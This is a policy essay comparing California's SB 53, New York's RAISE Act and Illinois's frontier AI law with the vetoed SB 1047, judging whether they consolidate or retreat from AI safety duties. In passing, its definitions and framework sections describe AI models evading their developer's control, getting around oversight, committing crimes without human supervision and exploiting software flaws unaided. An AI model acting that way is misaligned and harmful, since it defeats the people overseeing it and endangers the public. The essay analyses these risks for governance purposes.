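# Do California's and New York's Frontier AI Transparency Laws Mark Consolidation or Retreat?

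## The laws in question, and what consolidation or retreat would mean

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are the first American state laws aimed specifically at the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Both require the largest of those companies to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers. Neither law requires a company to pass an outside audit or prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

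In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties of care, audits and liability on developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Opinion has split over the lighter laws that followed. Some think they turned voluntary company practice into legal requirements, while others think states settled for a weak substitute for rules they could have had. As of 6 December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the new laws in force.

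### From company promises to three state laws

AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks for themselves. In these documents, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and commits to particular safeguards if a model shows them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's framework, for example, reserved a tier of safeguards, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Although no American statute required it to, the company reported in February 2025 a "substantial probability" that its next model would need that tier. In May, also without a statutory requirement, it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues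 recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Meanwhile, at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to test their models and set up safety protocols. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules. It counts 20 signatories at Seoul and ranks the commitments among the two lightest of the nine. Companies' practice fell short of even these commitments. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclose, the average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for what developers did to reduce them.

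SB 1047 would have replaced the promises with legal duties for models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold Brice reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, chiefly because it sorted models by size and cost instead of by the danger of their use. He still accepted compulsion in principle. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which also called for enforceable consequences for bad actors.

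That month he also asked three scholars for a report on how California should proceed: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June. The report offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and endorsed no bill. Under these principles, the state should draw on developers' expertise, because they know more about their models than anyone else, and independent parties should be able to check their claims.

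The group based the second half of that motto on history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies held internal findings about the climate that policymakers and the public did not fully see. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies need not share those motives, but that whoever does the internal research on a product knows things outsiders do not and has a commercial interest in the answer. Disclosure helps, but on its own it is "often insufficient and requires supplementary verification mechanisms". A more encouraging example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and the federal government made compulsory in new cars in 1968. The group warned that AI would allow much less time to turn a company's invention into a legal requirement.

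Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, took up the report within weeks. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office announced that the enlarged SB 53 "codifies" the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The working group's sixth principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislative findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat that sentence almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations.

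New York began with a stricter bill but ended up with nearly the same law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definitions almost verbatim. Illinois also adopted those definitions almost verbatim in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit.

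| Law | Governor signed | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 19 December 2025; rewritten text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit duties |

Lawyers interpret the result differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as an addition to a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes three states setting a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. The texts of the laws support the second view on who must comply and which risks are covered.

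### Whom the laws cover, and against what

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but if its developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. CSIS traces the high training threshold in American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

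Whoever trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic both exceed that threshold, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Because affiliates' revenue counts, Google DeepMind's status depends on its parent's revenue as well as its own. A start-up that trains such a model and has $200 million in revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but need not write a safety framework. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that only uses someone else's model has no duties under these definitions.

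Bommasani and colleagues point out that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, so a fixed compute threshold exempts more capable models over time. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but changing the threshold requires another act of the legislature.

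Catastrophic risk is narrower than the phrase suggests. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing something on a short list:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
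- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under these laws, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves both a large enough harm and a listed kind of conduct. Some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, present these as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is. If a chatbot's dangerous medical advice killed 60 people in separate households over a year, that would not qualify, because the deaths would not have come from a single incident or from any listed conduct. Even a ruinous cyberattack falls outside the second item on the list if human criminals direct the model at each step. Losses in share value never count as property damage, and the laws exclude harm from information that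 people could have found in much the same form elsewhere.

The safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is the developer's written protocol for assessing, managing and reducing these risks. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds and cybersecurity. Wiener presented SB 53 as a transparency measure, and the whole family of laws has come to be called "transparency-only". That label is contested because a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* even finds a duty of care in the catastrophic-risk standard. Still, the company decides what to promise in its framework.

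### What would count as consolidation, and what as retreat

Consolidation means that existing practices became binding, durable and able to grow. A practice is binding if the state can punish a company for abandoning it, durable if the company can't end it and only a legislature, a court or Congress can, and able to grow if lawmakers or regulators can add to it without starting over. A law can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a duty that expires after two years is binding but not durable, and a statute could make a practice permanent but forbid regulators to require more.

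Retreat means that lawmakers gave up duties within political reach and accepted weaker ones. The difficulty is mostly in deciding what counts as within reach. If a majority in both houses is enough, SB 1047 was within reach in California in 2024, and so was New York's release ban in 2025. If the governor in office must also sign, neither bill qualifies as it stood, and the question is whether an intermediate version would have become law. There is some support for doubting SB 1047's prospects, since CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed and the ones close to industry practice became law. Illinois provides evidence against that view, because its governor signed an audit duty of the kind that California had dropped. But he did so in July 2026, three months after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model reported to find thousands of software vulnerabilities unaided. That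 release had unsettled even the deregulatory White House, so his signature is only modest evidence about what Newsom would have signed ten months earlier.

The laws could mark both consolidation and retreat. A legislature can drop strong duties and, in the same act, make weaker existing practices compulsory. Much of the public disagreement comes from people comparing the same laws to different baselines, usually without saying which.

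#### SB 1047 as passed

Compared with the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 is a retreat, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls it a "pared-down successor". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift in several states after the veto, with more weight on transparency and less on liability. SB 1047 is a useful baseline because majorities voted for its text, but the comparison is limited because SB 1047 never took effect, while companies must comply with SB 53 today.

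#### Voluntary practice in 2024

The same statute looks like a gain when compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. The California legislature took this view in its findings, where it described published safety frameworks as an existing industry best practice but said that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same passage. The Brookings analysts agree that much of the law codifies what major companies "already claim to follow".

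The verb "claim" leaves open whether to compare SB 53 with what companies had promised by 2024 or with what they actually did. Compared with the promises, the law mostly adds enforcement and extends the same commitments to firms that never made them. It could add more relative to conduct, since disclosure scores of 47% and 31% suggest that companies fell well short of their promises, but only if someone checks that conduct has changed.

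#### What the risk requires

The hardest baseline to use is the level of protection the danger calls for, because no document records it and experts disagree about the danger itself. Bommasani and colleagues report that some expect AI-enabled attacks or loss of control to be decades away, while others think society-scale harm could come within months. They describe an "evidence dilemma", a term from the international scientific report on AI safety, in which governments risk acting wrongly if they act early and too late if they wait for proof.

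Judgments on this baseline have nonetheless been fairly consistent. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and quoted Newsom's own remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), defended SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, but said it should not be the final chapter. Some of that report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to the California agency that receives incident reports, so it is hardly the work of people hostile to the law or to the industry. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point"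 in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), though that does not mean transparency alone is enough.

This baseline also changes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. If the danger grows while the law stays the same, the law will fall further short each year. That would make it increasingly inadequate, but it would not be a retreat, because no one would have weakened the law.

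### Two invented cases

Suppose a company called Aster promises never to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for help with biological weapons and passed it. The laboratory has full access and a veto, but no law enforces the promise. Aster keeps it for two years, giving the public more protection than SB 53 would require. Then a rival releases a stronger model, and Aster removes the promise from its website.

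By the definitions above, Aster's promise consolidated nothing. It was strict, but it was neither binding nor durable, and it could grow only as long as Aster allowed it to. Its end is not a retreat either, because no lawmaker gave up a duty. It is still a loss when measured against what the risk requires, and anyone who judges only by how strict rules are on paper would have rated the two good years too highly.

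Now suppose that a state requires every large developer to publish one page a year listing the dangers it looked for, and fines those that don't. A developer must keep publishing even if it looks for very little. This duty is binding and durable, and whether it can grow depends on the rest of the statute. But it consolidates only publishing. Testing, which made Aster's promise worth having, remains voluntary. If the state got this law passed by dropping a bill on outside testing that the governor was ready to sign, it has consolidated publishing and retreated on testing.

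The two cases show that each duty has to be judged separately, and SB 53 has elements of both. A large frontier developer cannot drop its safety framework as Aster dropped its promise, because the law requires it to have one and comply with it. It can, however, rewrite the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore creates a lasting duty to have a framework and follow its current version, but does much less to keep the framework demanding.

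## The duties that were dropped

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, regardless of what they had committed to in their own frameworks. New York's legislature passed a comparable requirement in June 2025 and repealed it nine months later, at Governor Hochul's insistence.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and the most expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Its duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision, and any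 other harm of comparable severity, an open-ended category that SB 53 lacks.

Before a developer first trained a model, SB 1047 required it to have cybersecurity that could resist sophisticated attackers, the ability to shut everything down promptly, and a written "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. Companies chose when to apply their voluntary frameworks and how precisely to word them, but the protocol had to be precise enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the company was following it. Senior staff were responsible for compliance, and the attorney general could demand an unredacted copy of the protocol.

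A full shutdown meant stopping a model's training and shutting off every copy the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that others had downloaded, so a company could still publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the protocol had to explain how the company's tests allowed for later changes, such as further training or the removal of safeguards, so a company that planned to publish weights would have had to test for what others might do with them.

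Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The strictest provision barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This provision exempted training and evaluation but covered other internal uses. For example, a developer that used an unreleased model to work on its commercial products would have had to meet the same standard as one selling access to the public.

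No official had to approve a release. The developer decided first, and the attorney general could challenge that decision in court and seek an injunction. An ordinary negligence case usually starts after someone has been hurt, but this duty of reasonable care could have been enforced before release as well as after harm.

From 1 January 2026, a developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give it unredacted material and publish a redacted version of its report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first use or release and annually after that. Neither the audit nor the statement had to come before release, so an audit might have found a fault only after the public had the model.

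The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing power to identify any customer buying enough of it to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work.

The enrolled text gave the nine-member Board of Frontier Models no power to license or otherwise control any particular model, although Newsom described it as a state entity that would oversee the development of these models. The board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's yearly updates to the computing thresholds, its binding rules for auditors, and its guidance on preventing unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to consider the guidance but would not have been required to follow it.

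The largest penalties applied only where a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the market cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, was much shorter. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It imposed no duties before training and had no shutdown or audit requirement. Before deploying a model, a developer had to adopt and publish a safety protocol, keep repeatable test records, and put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It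 also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The next provision barred a company from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. As in SB 1047, deployment included the company's own use of the model outside training and evaluation. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by the kinds of weapons already listed or by a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

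Under the ban, harm from a person's misuse of the model counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented it.

Under the bill as passed, the attorney general could have asked a court to find a model's risk unreasonable even if the developer disagreed. The developer would therefore have had to delay the model, restrict it or add safeguards until it could defend the remaining risk to a judge. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) described the ban as covering a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk, but the bill contained no such condition. With that condition, a company could have avoided the ban by not assessing the risk.

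### When New York's audit disappeared

The law that Hochul signed in December 2025 did not require an audit, as the successive versions of the bill, called prints, show. Two law firms wrongly reported that it did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed a yearly independent audit among the law's duties. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* also reported audit duties and identified the signed bill as A6453-A.

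The audit requirement was in the original version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Assembly member Alex Bores introduced on 5 March. Open States' *A 6453*, a page that tracks the bill, dates the Assembly's A print to 16 May and its B print to 9 June. On 12 June, both houses passed the Senate's B print, which has no audit requirement. The 2026 amendment names the two B prints as the source of the article it repeals, which confirms that Hochul signed that version. Legislators had therefore cut the audit requirement by 9 June 2025, six months before she signed.

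The mistaken accounts help narrow down when the audit requirement was dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine says developers send the audit report to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. That division does not appear in the March version, and the B print includes it but has no audit. The description therefore fits only a version between the two, probably the A print. If so, the audit requirement stayed in the bill until 9 June, three days before the vote.

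MultiState attributed the audit's removal to concerns about cost and effectiveness, and a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, had singled out the audit section. Legislators also dropped the bill's whistleblower protections, which Bores's office thought New York labor law already largely covered. Hochul's demands came later, so they explain the loss of the ban but not of the audit.

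### What the March 2026 amendment removed and added

Signing a bill in exchange for a later rewrite, as Hochul did, is an established practice in New York. MultiState said it is used for anything from technical corrections to significant dilution, and estimated that Hochul had used it on about one bill in seven. The practice helps explain why New York's stricter bill was rewritten while California's was vetoed.

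The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. By those dates, the release ban was formally in force for about eight days before the amendment replaced it.

In December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) had reported, from a person familiar with the talks, that the ban, the safety standards and incident reporting would all go. Incident reporting survived. The final amendment removed:

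- the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- the separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- the duty to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests;
- the attorney general's right to see the safety protocol on request, free of nearly all redactions;
- the company's own use of a model from the definition of deployment;
- coverage of smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs;
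- the provision for injunctions, and nine-tenths of the maximum fines.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that developers also no longer have to publish a safety plan before releasing a model. This loss is smaller than it sounds, because the amended law requires every large frontier developer to have a published framework covering its frontier models, with no reference to release dates. A company that already qualifies as large must therefore have one when it releases its next model.

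The most important addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. It may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York's law can be expanded more easily than one with a fixed list of disclosures. But the office's rulemaking power does not cover new safety standards, so the legislature would have to pass another law to restore the ban.

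Large developers must also assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and send the office regular summaries of any they find, by default every three months. The old text would have prohibited such use if the risk was unreasonable, but the new one does not.

New York also added a requirement that resembles a licence. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. This duty applies before deployment but does not require any testing.

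Some changes widened the law. Smaller frontier developers now have to publish basic facts about their models and report incidents. The casualty threshold also fell from 100 people to more than 50, but the harm must now come from a single incident. The amended text is so close to California's that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two laws' framework and transparency-report duties identical.

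| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard set by law | Reasonable care against critical harm | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | None; company follows its own framework | None; company follows its own framework |
| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company's own use of a model | Under the same bar | Under the same bar | Risk summaries to the state | Risk summaries to the state |
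| Written safety plan | Before training | Before deployment | Continuing duty | Continuing duty |
| Full-shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Repeatable test records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Third-party audit | Yearly from 2026 | No; cut before passage | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No; cut before passage | Yes | No |
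| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ownership filing | No | No | No | At least every two years |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only law might be justified. He opposed SB 1047 because he thought that a model's size was a poor measure of its risk, that a law based on size would give the public false security, and that rules should rest on evidence about how AI is developing.

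#### Size as a measure of risk

Newsom argued that the bill's focus on large models would leave out smaller, specialized ones that might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

The first complaint is factually correct, as Bommasani and colleagues' point about falling computing needs confirms. But if a law misses some dangerous models, that is a reason to add them, not to exempt the large ones. SB 1047 would have partly addressed the problem by having the Government Operations Agency revise the computing thresholds every year. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost requirement, so dangerous models that cost less would still not have been covered.

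The second complaint is stronger for a medical device or a hiring program than for a general-purpose model. The same model can draft a tenant's letter and answer a question about pathogens, and its developer usually cannot know in advance which it will be asked to do. So a rule meant to keep models from helping people make weapons has to apply to the model itself. But setting does matter for some risks, and SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on the developer of a large model even if the developer offered it only for narrow, harmless work.

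Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold. It drops the training-cost test and reserves most duties for large developers, as measured by revenue, but revenue is no better a measure of danger. Only the legislature can change the threshold, so SB 53 is harder to update on this point than the bill he vetoed for being too rigid.

His two decisions are consistent if a rough threshold is acceptable for light duties but not for heavy ones. Wrongly requiring a harmless model's developer to publish a document does little damage, while wrongly exposing that developer to a release ban could do a lot. That position is reasonable, but it means his real objection was to the weight of the duties, and in his veto message he argued mainly about which models they covered.

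#### False security

Newsom's second premise was that people would believe the state had controlled AI when it had regulated only the most expensive models. His message offered no evidence that the public would believe this. The worry also depends on the first premise, because a law creates false confidence only if serious dangers lie outside it.

If the worry is right, it applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which leaves out the same smaller models and requires no outside auditor to check what companies publish. A reader who sees that a company's framework is "required by California law" could easily assume that the state has approved it. A stricter law might encourage even more misplaced trust, but it would also give people better reasons for trust.

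#### Evidence first

The third premise is the strongest. Newsom wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities, and he cited work then under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. SB 1047 was already tied to some of that work. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and the state's own guidance and audit rules had to be consistent with that guidance.

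The timetable was the weak point. Audits were to begin on 1 January 2026, but the first binding rules for auditors and the state's first guidance on preventing unreasonable risk were not due until 1 January 2027. Companies and auditors could have spent a year applying a standard that the state had not explained. SB 53 does better on this count because published frameworks and incident reports produce the kind of evidence Newsom said was missing.

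Yet legislators could have fixed the fault without abandoning either duty, by starting the audits a year later or delaying the ban until the guidance existed. Newsom also did not say what evidence would be sufficient. Without that threshold, the demand for evidence could justify postponing strong rules indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with his own refusal to wait for a catastrophe.

### How much was lost

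Wiener, Bores and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, now call the veto a mistake. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, California Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill in 2024, stand by their opposition. Whether the veto was a mistake depends largely on whether phrases such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" would have changed what companies did.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, so it adds a filter that stops most such requests. Two rivals have already released similar models with similar filters. Under SB 53, the main legal question is whether the developer's own framework permits release with a filter of that quality.

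The test under SB 1047 would have been whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. The California Legislature listed four considerations for judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how both compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risk. All were "relevant but not conclusive", so a favorable comparison with rivals' filters would have helped the developer's case without deciding it.

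An attorney general would have struggled to win a case under the ban before any harm occurred. The state would have had to persuade a judge that a disaster was too likely, using evidence that experts dispute, while the company pointed to competitors doing the same thing. Courts had no earlier cases on frontier models to follow. They probably would not have blocked many releases under the ban.

But the same uncertainty would have worried the developer, which could not have been sure that following its own protocol was enough, and an executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance. The comparison with competitors could also have raised standards across the industry. When Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, its rivals had no statutory reason to match them. Under SB 1047, a rival with a comparably powerful model and weaker safeguards would have had to explain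 the difference. But if every leading company had relaxed its safeguards together, each could have cited the others in its defence.

New York's ban would probably have been weaker in practice than California's, though its wording was almost as strong. Without an auditor or a signed statement, the attorney general would have relied more on the company's own account to learn that a risk existed.

The duties that did not depend on vague words are the clearer loss. Whether a company can shut down its models, or an outsider can repeat a test from the records, is a question of fact. An auditor can compare a specific promise with what the company did, even if nobody agrees on what risk is reasonable. However "reasonable care" was interpreted, these duties would have required new work from developers and let the state check whether the published frameworks described real practice.

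Timing strengthens the case that the veto was a mistake. SB 1047's audits would have begun on the day SB 53 took effect. Of the three states, only Illinois now requires audits, and they start two years later. The opponents' best argument is that a lighter law could spread, as SB 53 did to New York and Illinois, while Hochul refused a release ban much like SB 1047's. That supports leaving out the ban, but is weaker support for leaving out the audits, which Illinois added.

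## The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

Under SB 53, a court would mostly judge a large developer against the safety framework that the company wrote, whereas SB 1047 would have had the court apply a standard of care set in the statute. SB 53's rules are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the Legislature added in 2025. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the full set of rules, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

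### What goes into a framework

A large frontier developer must post on its website a framework describing how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
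5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running internal governance that makes sure all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

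The law sets no minimum for any of them. On thresholds, one company could comply by naming a test score above which it treats a model as dangerous, and another by writing that senior staff will weigh all the evidence for each model. A company that rarely uses outside testers can say so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

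The duty follows the "trust but verify" approach, which leaves the design of safeguards to the companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to make rules about it. A framework that skipped one of the ten topics would presumably break the law, since the attorney general can sue over a document that is not "compliant". How much detail each topic needs beyond a token paragraph will depend on which cases the attorney general brings and how courts decide them.

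An earlier draft would have required companies to describe their procedures "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, according to the same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The legislature dropped both requirements by September, but it tightened another. The July draft required companies to write, implement and publish a framework, and the final text adds "comply with". "Implement" arguably covered that already, but the addition prevents a company from defending itself by saying that it set up its procedures properly and then failed to follow them on one occasion.

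If a framework promises that a particular committee will review the test results before every release, a release without that review is a violation, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and finds partial alignment on three, vague alignment on five and none on two. It is right that the law lacks safety mandates, but it undersells the law by describing it as mere "disclosure of intentions", because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework.

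### Release reports, internal use and false statements

A framework describes a company's general procedures. SB 53 separately requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, before or when it deploys the model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework.

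The company may put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with their models. The duty therefore adds little for a company that already writes thorough ones. The July draft was stricter here too and would have required companies to disclose how much access outside testers had before release and for how long, whether those testers were independent, and what limits the company placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. Under the final wording, a developer could report that two outside laboratories tested a model without disclosing that they had only three days.

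A company must publish a release report only when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. It can use a powerful model in its own research for months without publishing anything about it. SB 53 covers this period by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

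The July draft would have made these assessments public. Now only officials who need the information may read the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause does not mention internal-use summaries. SB 53 also gives the office no power to order a company to address a risk that a summary reveals.

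Two bans on false statements back up these duties. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

A company must meet both halves of that exception, which the legislature added after July. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and later research proves the claim wrong. If the original tests were sound, the exception protects the company. If its own scientists had warned that the tests were broken, the announcement was probably unreasonable, even if the executive who made it was sincere. The bans also cover misleading statements about catastrophic risk outside the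 required documents, such as in a blog post, an interview or a voluntary safety policy.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand an unredacted protocol. Section 22757.12 does not grant this power, so the state would have to rely on its ordinary powers of investigation.

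### How a company can withdraw a promise to pause

Suppose a large developer called Halden promises in its framework to stop work on any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. Under the framework, work can resume only after an outside team confirms that the safeguards hold. On 1 March, tests show that Halden's newest model has this ability. A competitor is about to release a similar model.

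If Halden releases the model anyway on 10 March, it has broken its framework. The attorney general would not have to show that the model hurt anyone or that the release was unreasonable. Rewriting the promise on 15 March would not undo the violation, because the old version applied when Halden released the model.

Now suppose that Halden stops work on 1 March as promised. On 5 March it changes the framework so that it will pause only if its main competitors do too. It resumes work the next day, after a five-day pause, and releases the model on 10 March. SB 53 requires Halden to publish the new framework, with a justification, by 4 April. The law sets no test for the justification, so "our competitors have not paused" would be enough. No official has to approve the change, and the law does not forbid a company from weakening a promise just when the promise starts to constrain it.

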